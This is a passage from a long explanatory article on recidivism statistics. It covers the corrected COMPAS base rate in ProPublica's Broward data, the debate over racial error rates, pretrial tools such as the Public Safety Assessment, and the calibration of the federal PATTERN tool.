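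The simplest solution is to drop everyone screened too late. Another is survival analysis, which estimates the risk of a new arrest at each point from the people still under observation. Barenstein used it on 10,331 people, including those screened late, and got a two-year rate of 34%. Larson and colleagues had used a method of this kind for another part of their study, so that part does not have the error.

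The corrected rate of 36.2% may still be slightly too high. Non-reoffenders stay in the file only if they had two years at liberty, so several months in custody can exclude them but not a reoffender. Barenstein's figures suggest that this requirement excluded about one in ten non-reoffenders screened before mid-January 2014. Including them would lower the rate to about 34%, although they had less than two years in which to reoffend. Moving the cutoff to 15 January 2014 barely changes the corrected rate (36.3%).

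Other common practices have a milder form of the same problem. In the imaginary cohort at the start, the analyst removed 40 people who had died or moved away without a new arrest but kept anyone who had died or moved away after one. This raised the rate from 45% to 47%.

### Which statistics the error changes

Larson and colleagues counted a score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as a prediction that the person would reoffend. They chose this cutoff because Northpointe's guide says supervision agencies are more interested in medium and high scores than in low ones. The table shows how the cutoff performed before and after Barenstein's correction.

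| | ProPublica's file | One cutoff for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| Base rate | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| Flagged people who reoffended (PPV) | 61% | 52% |
| People with low scores who reoffended | 31% | 24% |
| False positive rate | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| False negative rate | 37.4% | 37.3% |

The correction removes only reoffenders, so it does not change the false positive rate, which is calculated from people who did not reoffend. It removes nearly a third of the reoffenders, but the false negative rate barely changes because the 998 late-screened reoffenders it removes had similar scores to the rest. COMPAS had flagged 62% of those removed and 63% of those who remain.

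The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.94 in both versions, and the PPV falls only because the base rate does. ProPublica reported that the score correctly predicted reoffending 61% of the time, but with one cutoff for everyone, only slightly more than half of flagged defendants reoffended. Defendants with low scores were less likely to reoffend than the published figures suggested.

The correction also affects where a judge might set a cutoff score. In ProPublica's file, reoffenders begin to outnumber non-reoffenders at a score of a little over 5, close to where the medium label starts. In the corrected file, they do so at almost 7. Barenstein read both scores off a graph, so they are approximate.

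Barenstein does not suggest that Northpointe made the same mistake when it developed COMPAS. But Northpointe used ProPublica's files in its reply to ProPublica, and Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016) used them in another well-known reply. Neither group noticed the error, so both sides of the dispute used a base rate that was too high.

### Violent reoffending

People still quote a two-year rate of 17.3% for violent reoffending in Broward. The figure probably comes from ProPublica's violent-reoffending file of 4,743 people, which *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists alongside its general reoffending file. The counts in Larson and colleagues' article for ProPublica give lower rates of 16.2% (652 of 4,020 people) in one analysis and 11.4% (736 of 6,454) in another.

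Barenstein recalculated only the general rate, but he reports that the violent data have the same error. The public file of 4,743 people has a second error: it leaves out everyone whose new offence was non-violent, though they belong in the denominator as people who did not reoffend violently. Suppose that, in the earlier example, 50 of the 216 reoffenders with full windows and 18 of the 80 late-screened reoffenders had committed a violent offence.

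| People included | Violent reoffenders | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a full window | 50 | 600 | 8.3% |
| The same, plus late-screened violent reoffenders | 68 | 618 | 11.0% |
| The same, minus non-violent reoffenders | 68 | 452 | 15.0% |

The violent reoffending rates in Broward follow the same pattern. The rate is 11.4% in the larger group and 16% or 17% in the groups that leave out non-violent reoffenders. Late-screened people made up 31% of all reoffenders. If they made up the same share of violent reoffenders, removing them from the larger group would leave about 510 violent reoffenders among 6,228 people, or about 8%. That is less than half of the 17.3% that people quote.

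The same correction would lower the PPV of the COMPAS violence score from 20% to about 14%. ProPublica called the score "remarkably unreliable" at forecasting violent crime, based on the 20% figure. But the score's likelihood ratio was 1.89, almost the same as the general score's, so the low PPV mostly reflects how rare the outcome is.

Researchers who rebuild the cohort from the original records also get different rates. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*, found that 45.5% of their Broward sample had a new charge within two years and 21.0% had a violent one. The first rate is close to ProPublica's uncorrected 45.1% but does not confirm it, because their sample includes only the 1,954 people for whom they could also calculate another pretrial tool's score, and they count any new charge, starting from the date of the original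 charge or of release from prison.

Wang and colleagues also calculated rates for Kentucky, where 20.4% of people had a new charge of any kind within two years and 3.4% had a violent one. For Kentucky they counted only charges that led to a conviction, but for Broward they counted all charges because they had no conviction data for the later ones. People in Broward may reoffend more than people in Kentucky, but these figures aren't comparable enough to tell by how much. The researchers warn against comparing a model's performance in the two places.

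### The dispute over race

ProPublica's main finding was that COMPAS's error rates differed by race. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had flagged 45% of Black people and 23% of white people. Among those who did reoffend, it had given a low score to 28% of Black people and 48% of white people. When Larson and colleagues counted only scores of 8 or more as a flag, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black people and 5% for white people, but the ratio between them rose from about two to about three.

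In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe (now equivant) "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias and argues that COMPAS has "predictive parity", meaning that the PPV is about the same for each group. Both sides counted the same mistaken flags but divided them by different totals.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken flags | 805 | 349 |
| As a share of people who did not reoffend (ProPublica) | 45% of 1,795 | 23% of 1,488 |
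| As a share of people whom the tool flagged (Northpointe) | 37% of 2,174 | 41% of 854 |

By Northpointe's measure, the flag was wrong slightly more often for white defendants. The company also objected that ProPublica had not reported overall accuracy. Overall accuracy, the share of predictions that were right, was 64% for Black defendants and 67% for white defendants. In ProPublica's analysis, the tool ranked people within each group almost equally well, with a concordance of about 62% for both.

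Barenstein's correction leaves ProPublica's finding intact, but it makes predictive parity a little less exact.

| | Black, ProPublica's file | Black, one cutoff | White, ProPublica's file | White, one cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |
| PPV | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

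The gap between the two PPVs grows from four points to six. Both groups lose reoffenders, but the white group loses a slightly larger share of its own.

ProPublica's second argument came from a regression model. Larson and colleagues compared defendants of the same age and sex with similar records and the same outcome, and found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to have a medium or high score. This is weaker evidence than the error rates. Rudin and others (2020), cited by Wang and colleagues, found that COMPAS does not seem to use age in the simple way that ProPublica's model assumed. If a model handles age wrongly, it can attribute to race a difference that age produces. Once Rudin and colleagues allowed for age and criminal history, the scores did not seem to depend on race. They also found that a model using only age had similar racial gaps in its error rates.

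### Why unequal base rates lead to unequal errors

A model that uses only age can produce the same gaps because, when base rates differ, some gap is unavoidable. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed this with an equation that connects the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR) to the PPV and the base rate, *p*:

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

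The equation rearranges the PPV formula from the first section. In a group of *N* people, the tool correctly flags (1 − FNR)·*p·N* people. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones. At a PPV of 60%, for example, there are 40 mistaken flags for every 60 correct ones. Dividing the number of mistaken flags by the (1 − *p*)·*N* people who did not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

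Suppose a tool has a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but 50% of the first group reoffend and 30% of the second.

| Base rate | Correct flags | Mistaken flags | People who did not reoffend | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 of 500 | 200 | 500 | 40% |
| 30% | 180 of 300 | 120 | 700 | 17% |

The same share of flagged people reoffend in both groups, and the tool flags the same share of reoffenders in each. But a person who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group. That group has more reoffenders, so the tool flags more people there, which produces a larger number of mistaken flags among fewer non-reoffenders.

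A developer could equalise the false positive rates, but then either the PPV or the false negative rate would have to differ between the groups. To bring the first group's false positive rate down to 17% with the same PPV, the tool could flag only about 129 of that group's 500 reoffenders, which would raise its false negative rate from 40% to 74%. If the tool became better at distinguishing reoffenders from non-reoffenders in the first group, it could keep the false negative rate at 40%. But a flag would then be right 78% of the time in the first group and 60% of the time in the second, so a judge would have to read the same label differently depending on the person's race. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the tool never flags anyone by mistake.

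The Broward figures fit the equation. For Black defendants in ProPublica's file, a base rate of 51%, a PPV of 63% and a false negative rate of 28% give a false positive rate of 45%. For white defendants, figures of 39%, 59% and 48% give a false positive rate of 23%. If the base rate for Black defendants had been 39%, with the same PPV and false negative rate, their false positive rate would have been 27%. Most of the gap in false positive rates is therefore associated with the gap in base rates. The equation rules out equal error rates but does not fix the size of each gap, so a tool with the same PPV could have had a smaller gap in one rate and a larger gap in the other.

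Chouldechova shows that Black and white defendants with the same COMPAS score reoffended at about the same rate, and concludes that the flag must have the same PPV in both groups. That follows only if the flagged people in each group have the same mix of scores. Suppose that in both groups 50% of people with a score of 6 reoffend, and 70% of those with a score of 9. If half of the flagged people in one group have a 6 and half have a 9, the PPV is 60%. If three quarters of the flagged people in the other group have a 6 and the rest have a 9, it is 55%. In Broward, white defendants' scores were concentrated at the low end, while Black defendants' scores were spread evenly. This could explain why the PPV was a few points higher for Black defendants even though people with the same score reoffended at about the same rate in both groups. The equation holds whatever the PPVs are.

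Chouldechova's larger concern is what happens when a flag leads to a harsher penalty. Suppose a county holds every flagged defendant for 30 days and releases the rest immediately. With the Broward error rates, among people who would not reoffend, Black defendants would spend an average of 13.5 days in jail and white defendants 7. Among people who would reoffend, the averages would be 21.6 and 15.7 days. Each difference is the length of the penalty multiplied by the difference in error rates. She also found that the gap in false positive rates remained among people charged only with misdemeanors who had few earlier offences, so the more serious records of some defendants do not fully explain it.

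She argues that balancing the error rates is sometimes better, even though a given score would then usually mean something different for each group. The balance of harms is different when a high score leads to help instead of punishment, because a mistaken flag may then do the person little harm.

All of these calculations take the base rate as given, and the Broward base rate counts new arrests. Russell attributes racial differences in base rates largely to structural racism, including the way police have patrolled Black neighbourhoods. If two flagged men commit the same offence and police arrest only one, the data will contain one correct flag and one false positive. Unequal policing could therefore change the base rates and both error rates, and nobody can measure by how much from arrest records alone.

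### Which group has more false positives

Russell also writes that when white people have a lower base rate than Black people, a model will produce more false positives among white people and more false negatives among Black people. ProPublica found the reverse in Broward. Both can be right because Russell is writing about a different kind of prediction.

In his example, a model predicts that 40% of the people it classes as high risk will be re-arrested, but the actual rate is 30% for white people and 50% for Black people. If the high-risk class contains 100 people from each group, the model wrongly flags 70 white people and 50 Black people. If an agency instead treated all 200 as low risk, it would miss the 30 white people and 50 Black people who are re-arrested. Russell's statement is correct when an agency applies a single prediction to both groups and that prediction is too high for one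 and too low for the other.

When a tool has the same PPV in both groups, the group with the lower base rate can have fewer mistaken flags and a lower false positive rate. In the example with base rates of 50% and 30%, the group with the lower base rate has 120 mistaken flags against 200, and a false positive rate of 17% against 40%. COMPAS comes close to this case for Black and white defendants. Of the three measures, only the share of flags that were wrong is higher for white defendants, at 41% against 37% in ProPublica's file and 51% against 45% with one cutoff for everyone.

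Russell's statement fits better when the groups are men and women. Larson and colleagues estimate that 61.2% of men and 47.5% of women with a score of 8 or more reoffended within two years. Broward used the same scale for both, although Northpointe sells a separate one for women.

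## Pretrial risk tools and the Public Safety Assessment

Broward County used COMPAS mainly before trial, but ProPublica's two-year window probably outlasted most of the cases. A judge deciding on pretrial release is concerned with the period until the case ends in a conviction, an acquittal or a dismissal, and tests of pretrial tools usually stop counting then. That period may be a week for one defendant and two years for another, and it is longer where the courts are slower.

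Pretrial rates also leave out the many defendants who stay in jail until their cases end. They cannot miss a hearing or commit a burglary, so researchers follow only released defendants, and the rate depends on whom judges release. Suppose police arrest 1,000 people, of whom 200 have a 40% chance of a new arrest if released and 800 have a 15% chance. If judges release everyone, the base rate is 20%. If they detain the 200 riskiest people, the rate among the other 800 is 15%. A county that stopped detaining those 200 people would see its rate rise by a third, although no one's chance of a new arrest if released had changed.

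### Slow courts and fast courts

Two hypothetical counties have identical defendants. In each month after release, 4% of those not yet rearrested are rearrested. One county closes every case after three months and the other after nine.

| | Cases last three months | Cases last nine months |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest before the case ends | 11.5% | 30.7% |
| New arrest within three months of release | 11.5% | 11.5% |
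| First arrests per 100 person-months at risk | 4 | 4 |

The slow county's base rate is more than two and a half times as high, only because its defendants spend longer awaiting trial. A fixed window of three months removes the difference. But real cases within a county vary in length, and an analyst who chooses a six-month window has to decide what to do with people whose cases close after two months. Dropping them excludes the quickest cases, and following them after their cases close includes time that some will spend in prison.

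A hazard rate is the number of events per unit of time at risk, so it can be used for cases of any length. Each person's time at risk runs until a first new arrest or the end of the case, whichever comes first. In the slow county, 1,000 defendants have 307 first arrests over about 7,700 person-months, or about 4 per 100 person-months. Barenstein's survival analysis of the Broward data uses the same idea. The method assumes that when a case closes is unrelated to the person's risk, which is doubtful because prosecutors may drop weak cases early and a new arrest may prolong an old case.

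In real counties, the monthly risk usually falls the longer people go without a new offence, as it does in the US prison cohorts. The average monthly risk over nine months will therefore usually be lower than the average over three. However, *Time-Free Effects in Predicting Recidivism Using Both Fixed and Variable Follow-Up Periods* (Flores, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) found no such decline among low-risk people. The study also compared logistic regression, which uses a fixed window, with Cox regression, which models the hazard and allows windows of different lengths. The two methods gave similar estimates of how well a tool predicts, and the estimates barely changed after seven months of follow-up. An evaluator can therefore often rely on a tool's ranking of people even when the base rate is still climbing, but many pretrial cases in state courts close well before seven months.

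For missed court dates, the number of hearings may matter more than the number of days. A defendant with a 5% chance of missing any one hearing has a 14% chance of missing at least one of three, and a 40% chance of missing at least one of ten. In March 2022, New Mexico's supreme court ordered extra status hearings for defendants who were out of custody. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) reports that the rate of missed court dates was 19.7% in cases opened before the pandemic, 29.7% in cases opened during it and 33.5% in later cases. Severson and Ferguson think the extra hearings are the main reason for the increase. The order came two years into the pandemic, so it may not explain all of the first increase, but the rate of new criminal activity did not change significantly over the same periods.

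### What the validation studies measured

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a pretrial tool from Arnold Ventures, a US philanthropic organisation. It uses nine items, including age, pending charges, earlier convictions and earlier missed court dates. Staff can find all nine in official records without an interview. The items produce separate scores from 1 to 6 for missing court, a new arrest and a new violent arrest. Many courts reduce the violence score to a flag that is on or off. Federal courts use a different tool, the Pretrial Risk Assessment (PTRA), which has 11 items and a single score.

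*Validation and Predictive Bias Testing of the Public Safety Assessment* (DeMichele, Tueller and colleagues, 2023) tested the PSA on people booked into the jail in Fulton County, Georgia, which includes most of Atlanta. Arnold Ventures supported the research. The county was not yet using the tool, so the researchers calculated scores from old records, and the scores could not have influenced the judges. They excluded juveniles, people held only for violating probation or parole, and bookings with no usable court record. They counted a person as released if the jail let them out at any time before the case ended, even after weeks in custody.

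Local officials in Fulton wrote their own list of violent offences, slightly shorter than the list of 49 that Arnold Ventures supplies. A shorter list lowers the measured rate of new violent arrests. It also changes the scores, because the PSA adds points for a current violent charge and past violent convictions. DeMichele and colleagues ran the analysis with both lists and found little difference in the results.

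The Bernalillo County study, which covers Albuquerque, includes only felony cases. Severson and Ferguson looked for new criminal activity in the records of the county's two courts and left out breaches of city and county ordinances. In *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025) then tested the tool in other parts of New Mexico. They discarded four of six judicial districts because of poor jail records, and kept 10,872 of 53,268 cases. They counted any new arrest or charge and reported successes instead of failures, so a 20% rate of new criminal activity appears as a "public safety rate" of 80%.

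*Revalidating the Federal Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (PTRA)* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and Hicks) counted arrests for felonies and misdemeanors but not for technical violations. Its violent category covered homicide, kidnapping, sexual assault, robbery and assault. It had to exclude arrests by federal agencies because the records did not distinguish them from surrenders to start a sentence. *Revising the Pretrial Risk Assessment (PTRA)* (Valdez Hoffer and Lowenkamp) later repeated the test on newer cases.

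| Place and period | Released defendants or cases studied | Share released | Time at risk | Missed court | New arrest or charge | New violent arrest or charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fulton County, 2017–18 | 20,209 | 60% | Until the case ended, or the end of 2019 | 16.4% | 24.5% | 7.4% |
| Bernalillo County, 2017–23 | 22,387 | About 69% | Median 50 days | 25.1% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| Two other New Mexico districts, 2019–24 | 10,872 | 83% | Mean 114 days | 24% | 20% | 6% |
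| Federal courts, 2009–15 | 85,369 | 50% | Mean 11.3 months | 1.7% | 6.4% | 1.0% |
| Federal courts, 2016–22 | 114,827 | 47% | Not reported | 1.6% | 8.1% | 1.5% |

For the study in the third row, Severson and colleagues say they kept only released defendants, but their summary lists about 17% of the sample as not released. If those people stayed in the denominator, the rate of new arrests or charges among released defendants could be as high as 24%.

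Federal defendants have by far the lowest rates despite the longest time at risk. Dividing each rate by the average time at risk gives about 5 people with a new arrest or charge per 100 person-months in the two New Mexico districts, and about 0.6 in the federal courts between 2009 and 2015. The base rates differ by a factor of three, and these rough hazard rates by a factor of nine. The missing federal arrests explain some of this. The defendants also differ: only 5% of those released in the later federal study were charged with a violent offense, against a third in Fulton. Federal judges also revoked the release of 8.1% of defendants, more than the share with a new arrest, and revocation usually ends a person's time at risk.

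The arrest rate rose from 6.4% to 8.1% between the two federal studies. Defendants may have offended more, or the courts may have taken longer to resolve cases, especially during the pandemic. Valdez Hoffer and Lowenkamp do not report the average time on release, so readers cannot tell how much each contributed.

Cohen and colleagues also dropped 24,376 released defendants, more than a fifth of the total, because their cases were still open. This avoids ProPublica's mistake because it removes people with and without new arrests alike. But longer cases are more likely to be open when a study ends, so the cases left in the sample are shorter than average and the rate is probably a little low.

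The same PSA score can correspond to different rates of new arrest in different places. Among people with the lowest score for new arrests, 13% were arrested again in Fulton, compared with 8% in both New Mexico studies. Among people with the highest score, the rates were 52% in Fulton, 40% in the two New Mexico districts and 30% in Bernalillo. The tool ranked people in the right order everywhere, but a judge in Bernalillo who relied on Fulton's figures would overestimate the risk for people with the highest score by more than 20 percentage points. Bernalillo's median of 50 days at risk probably accounts for part of the gap.

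Rates of new arrest can differ even between neighbouring counties. *PSA Research*, a set of summaries by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the project that promotes the tool, includes two Washington State studies of people booked in 2017 and 2018, by much the same team. Pierce County released 64% of them and Thurston County 68%. In Pierce, 29.3% had a new arrest and 8.3% a new violent one, compared with 16.5% and 4.2% in Thurston. The summaries do not give time at risk, so the twofold difference in violent arrests could come from behaviour, policing or the speed of the courts.

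### How selective a violence flag would have to be

New violent arrests are the rarest of the three outcomes, and they weigh heavily in decisions to detain. Pollanen works out how good a flag would have to be for most of the people it marks to go on to have one. His bound is the PPV formula in terms of odds, which a flag multiplies by the likelihood ratio (LR):

PPV / (1 − PPV) = LR × *p* / (1 − *p*)

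To reach a chosen PPV, a tool therefore needs

LR ≥ PPV / (1 − PPV) × (1 − *p*) / *p*

At a base rate of 3%, a tool needs a likelihood ratio of at least 97/3, or about 32, to reach a positive predictive value (PPV) of 50%. Suppose 300 of 10,000 released defendants will have a violent arrest. A tool that flags 40% of those 300 and 10% of everyone else has a likelihood ratio of 4. It correctly flags 120 people and mistakenly flags 970, for a PPV of 11%. To reach 50% while still flagging the same 120 people, it would have to cut its mistaken flags from 970 to 120.

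Pollanen estimates that current tools achieve ratios of about 2 to 6, based on an AUC of around 0.7 or less in published studies and a ratio of 4.3 that he calculated for COMPAS. The COMPAS figure is probably too high because it comes from the ProPublica file that leaves out non-violent reoffenders, who tend to have higher scores than people with no new offence. Without them, the flag seems to make fewer mistakes.

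The validation studies allow a direct check. The table uses the violence flag in New Mexico, the top two violence scores in Fulton, and the highest of five risk categories in the later federal study.

| | Base rate | PPV of the flag | Likelihood ratio | Ratio needed for a 50% PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernalillo County | 4.8% | 8.7% | 1.9 | 20 |
| Two other New Mexico districts | 5.7% | 12.7% | 2.4 | 16 |
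| Fulton County | 7.4% | 21.6% | 3.4 | 12 |
| Federal courts, 2016–22 | 1.5% | 3.6% | 2.4 | 64 |

All four ratios fall at or near the bottom of Pollanen's range, although the federal tool was not designed to predict violence specifically. In Harris County, Texas, Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research reports violent arrests for 10.2% of flagged people and 3.6% of the rest, which implies a ratio of no more than 3. A stricter cutoff can raise the ratio, but it misses more of the people who are later arrested for violence. Fulton's top two scores have the highest PPV in the table but include only 86 of the 1,501 people with a new violent arrest.

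The required ratio ranges from 12 to 64 in these studies, partly because each place defines violence and measures time differently. Pollanen's 3% refers to arrests for violent felonies, which are rarer than the offences on Fulton's list. A county could lower the required ratio by counting more minor assaults or taking longer to close cases. The flag would then be right more often without being any better at identifying dangerous people.

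The 50% target is also open to argument. Pollanen takes it from the civil standard of proof, "more likely than not", and uses it as a benchmark, not as a statement of detention law. Federal law requires clear and convincing evidence that a defendant is dangerous, a standard that judges in one survey put at about 75%. Meeting it would require a ratio of 97 at a 3% base rate. Someone who thinks a violent felony is far worse than some weeks in jail might accept a much lower probability. Pollanen expresses the trade-off as a "number needed to detain", which is 1 divided by the PPV. With a ratio of 4 and a base rate of 3%, a court would detain about nine flagged people to prevent one violent offence, assuming that detention prevents it. He wants risk reports to give judges this number.

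### Why recalibration does not help

When a tool's predictions are too high or too low, developers often recalibrate it by converting each score into a probability that matches the observed rate. Pollanen proves that this leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged if higher scores always get higher probabilities. The same people are above the matching cutoff after recalibration, so the tool flags the same share of people who will have the outcome and the same share of those who will not. Some methods give several scores the same probability, which removes some possible cutoffs but adds no information.

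Recalibration can still be useful to a judge. It would correct a misleading report that gives a flagged person a 40% risk when the true figure is 11%, though the flag would still be wrong eight times out of nine.

### Heavier policing and the records behind a score

Pollanen also models what happens when police watch one group more closely than another. The tool in his model counts yes/no items, such as an earlier arrest or a pending charge, and flags anyone with enough of them. He assumes that the two groups have the same base rate of violence, that the items are independent among people with the same outcome in the same group, and that people who will be violent have similar records in both groups. The groups differ only in that people who will not be violent have longer records in the more heavily policed group.

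Suppose a tool has three items and flags anyone with at least two. Among people who will not be violent, each item applies to 15% of the lightly policed group and 35% of the heavily policed one. The tool wrongly flags 6% of these people in the first group and 28% in the second. The items are a little over twice as common in the heavily policed group, but the mistaken flags are more than four times as common. The gap widens with more items. Since the tool flags the same share of people who will be violent in each group, its likelihood ratio and PPV are lower in the heavily policed group. In Pollanen's example, with ten partly correlated items and a base rate of 3%, the PPV is 64% in the lightly policed group and 11% in the heavily policed one.

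The assumption about violent people's records is the weakest, because heavier policing should lengthen their records as well. When Pollanen allows for this, the gap in PPV narrows from about sixfold to fivefold. He does not vary the assumption of equal base rates. Since the outcome is an arrest, heavier policing would probably raise the recorded rate of violence in the heavily policed group, which would push its measured PPV back up.

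He also compares the model with the COMPAS data, where Black defendants had 1.8 times as many recorded risk factors as white defendants and 2.9 times the false positive rate for violence. This fits the model but does not show that policing is the cause, because Chouldechova's equation implies a similar gap whenever recorded base rates differ, as they do in Broward.

Laufer (2020), in *Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments*, points out that a felony conviction raises a person's score at every later assessment, and that a harsher decision based on that score may make another arrest more likely. Validation studies usually score each person once, so they do not detect this feedback.

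### The people whom courts detain

The main objection to Pollanen's argument is that nobody observes what detained people would have done. If judges detain the most dangerous defendants, the violence rate among those they release understates the rate for all defendants, and the bound makes prediction look harder than it is. Fulton's judges, who didn't see the scores, did tend to detain higher-risk defendants. The average score for new arrests was 3.3 among the people they detained and 2.5 among those they released. But nearly two thirds of the people they detained scored 3 or less for missing court. In the federal courts, the scores of detained and released defendants overlap by about 60%, which Valdez Hoffer and Lowenkamp find somewhat reassuring about using rates from released defendants to estimate rates for detained ones.

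Pollanen replies that a judge needs the probability of violence if the person is released, which the rate among released defendants estimates. He accepts that the rate for all defendants may be higher, and says that this makes his analysis more conservative. A higher base rate would make it less conservative, because it lowers the ratio a tool needs.

His second reply is stronger. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018) used the roughly random assignment of cases to lenient and strict judges, and found that releasing borderline defendants raised violent crime by about 0.5 percentage points. Even if the true base rate were 6% instead of 3%, the required ratio would still be about 16. However, the 2018 study's estimate is for defendants on whom judges disagree, so it is little evidence about people whom every judge would detain.

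He ends with a dilemma for supporters of the tools. If detained people are much more dangerous than released people, judges are already identifying them without help. If a tool predicts poorly among released people, there is little reason to trust it for detained people. A supporter could answer that the two groups are not comparable. Judges detain the people who look most dangerous, so the flagged people they release are those they had some reason to trust. The flag may therefore seem weaker among released defendants than it would among all defendants.

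If the people Fulton detained had the same rate of new violent arrests as released people with the same scores, their rate would be about 9%, and the rate for all 33,904 defendants would be about 8%. The ratio a flag needs to be right half the time would then fall only from 12 to 11. The true rate could be higher, because judges also know things the score leaves out, such as threats to a witness. But for a flag with a ratio of 3.4 to be right half the time, about 45% of the people Fulton detained would have to be arrested for violence if released, six times the rate among those who were released.

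## PATTERN in US federal prisons and the meaning of "high risk"

In US federal prisons, a person's risk level affects how soon they can leave. The First Step Act of 2018 required the Department of Justice to assess everyone in Federal Bureau of Prisons custody. Consultants to the department's research agency, the National Institute of Justice, built PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), which rates each person as minimum, low, medium or high risk.

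People whose offences do not disqualify them can earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days in which they meet the programme's conditions, and people at minimum or low risk can earn 5 more days. The credits count towards early release or a move to home confinement or a halfway house. People at medium or high risk must also petition the warden to use their credits, according to *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report from GAO, the agency that audits the government for Congress.

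### Whom and what PATTERN counts

PATTERN consists of four scoring sheets, which predict any recidivism and violent recidivism separately for men and women. The sheets use 15 items in total, including age, criminal history, misconduct in prison and courses completed. On the men's general sheet, being under 26 adds 35 points and being over 60 adds none. The longest criminal records add 40 points, and completing 11 or more courses subtracts 12.

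General recidivism means a new arrest or a return to federal prison within three years of release. Traffic offences do not count, except driving while drunk or drugged. A return to federal prison for a technical violation counts even without a new arrest. Violent recidivism means an arrest for homicide, sexual assault, robbery, assault, a weapons offence or another violent offence, so an arrest for having an illegal gun could count as violent even if nobody was hurt.

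The developers' successors set the points for the current version, 1.3, using people released in fiscal years 2009 to 2013 (October to September), and tested them on people released later. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) gives the rates for releases up to 2017, and its *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) gives those for 2019.

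| Fiscal year of release | Releases studied | Any recidivism within three years | Violent recidivism within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–13 (used to set the points) | 150,592 | 47.7% | 15.2% |
| 2014–15 | 74,375 | 45.4% | 15.0% |
| 2016 | 42,353 | 44.5% | 14.6% |
| 2017 | 38,333 | 44.6% | 15.9% |
| 2019 | 40,293 | 44.8% | 17.2% |

The 44.6% for 2017 may be a misprint. Multiplying the rate at each risk level by the share of people at that level and adding the results gives 46.6%. The same calculation reproduces the published figures for the other years.

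The cohorts leave out people due for deportation, people known to have died within three years, and most people who entered prison before September 2006, whose records lack some of the items. Those in the last group who were released in 2019 had served about twelve years or more and made up 5.7% of that year's eligible releases. Leaving them out probably raises the base rate slightly, since people released after very long sentences tend to be older.

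Of the people released in 2019, 27.0% reoffended within one year, 38.0% within two and 44.8% within three. The three-year rate was 46.8% for men and 31.4% for women. Among people released from state prisons in 2012, 61.5% were arrested within three years, well above the federal rate even though the federal rate also counts returns to prison.

### The pandemic and the 2019 releases

The three-year windows for the 2019 releases closed between October 2021 and September 2022, so everyone in that cohort spent at least half of the window in the pandemic. The National Institute of Justice did not estimate how the pandemic affected their recidivism rate. It warned only about the next cohort, for which the pandemic may also have changed decisions about whom to release early.

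The scores allow a rough test of whether the pandemic lowered measured recidivism. People released in 2016 finished their three-year follow-up before it began. Between the 2016 and 2019 releases, men's average score on the general sheet rose from 34.7 to 36.6. Each extra point goes with roughly 6% higher odds of recidivism, so the men's rate should have risen by about two percentage points. It rose only from about 46.4% to 46.8%. Fewer arrests during lockdowns could explain the difference, but slow courts could not, because PATTERN counts arrests rather than convictions.

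By contrast, the share of men with a violent arrest rose at all four risk levels on the violent sheet. Among those at high risk, it rose from 35.6% for the 2016 releases to 38.7% for the 2019 releases. If the pandemic affected both outcomes, it lowered the other one and may have raised violent arrests, so no single correction would work for both.

The institute planned to review people released in fiscal 2020, the first cohort to include people scored with PATTERN before release, but it does not seem to have published the review. In the journal article *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment*, Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn (2025), two of whom were consultants on the earlier reviews, tested the tool's accuracy and its neutrality between racial groups. Version 1.3 is still in use. The GAO gives the same three-year rate of about 45%.

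That 45% is not comparable to the rate for people released under the act, who are mostly at minimum or low risk and many of whom have been free for less than three years. *First Step Act* (Bhati, 2024), an analysis for the Council on Criminal Justice, instead estimated a rate for earlier releases with similar risk levels and follow-up. An earlier version of the analysis put the reduction in recidivism at 37%, according to Criminal Legal News. That comparison is still imperfect because it followed the earlier group from 2019 to 2021 and the later one from 2020 to 2022, so the pandemic covered more of the later group's follow-up.

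### Predicted and observed rates

PATTERN assigns each person a point score and a risk level, but not a percentage chance of reoffending. The closest thing to a prediction is the recidivism rate at each level among people released in 2009–13, which later cohorts should match if the tool is well calibrated. The table shows the three-year rates for men.

| Men's level | 2009–13 | 2014–15 | 2016 | 2017 | 2019 |
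|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General: minimum | 11% | 10.8% | 10.4% | 11.3% | – |
| General: low | 32% | 30.3% | 29.5% | 30.5% | – |
| General: medium | 55% | 53.0% | 51.6% | 53.8% | – |
| General: high | 75% | 73.6% | 73.9% | 74.8% | – |
| Violent: minimum | 2% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Violent: low | 10% | 9.2% | 8.8% | 9.7% | 10.3% |
| Violent: medium | 20% | 21.3% | 19.9% | 20.4% | 21.1% |
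| Violent: high | 35% | 35.0% | 35.6% | 36.5% | 38.7% |

The general rates for 2019 are missing because the cut points, the scores that separate one level from the next, had changed by then. The largest gap in the table is under four percentage points. This is much better than the result for the sexual reoffending predictors in England and Wales, where observed rates were about twice the predicted ones.

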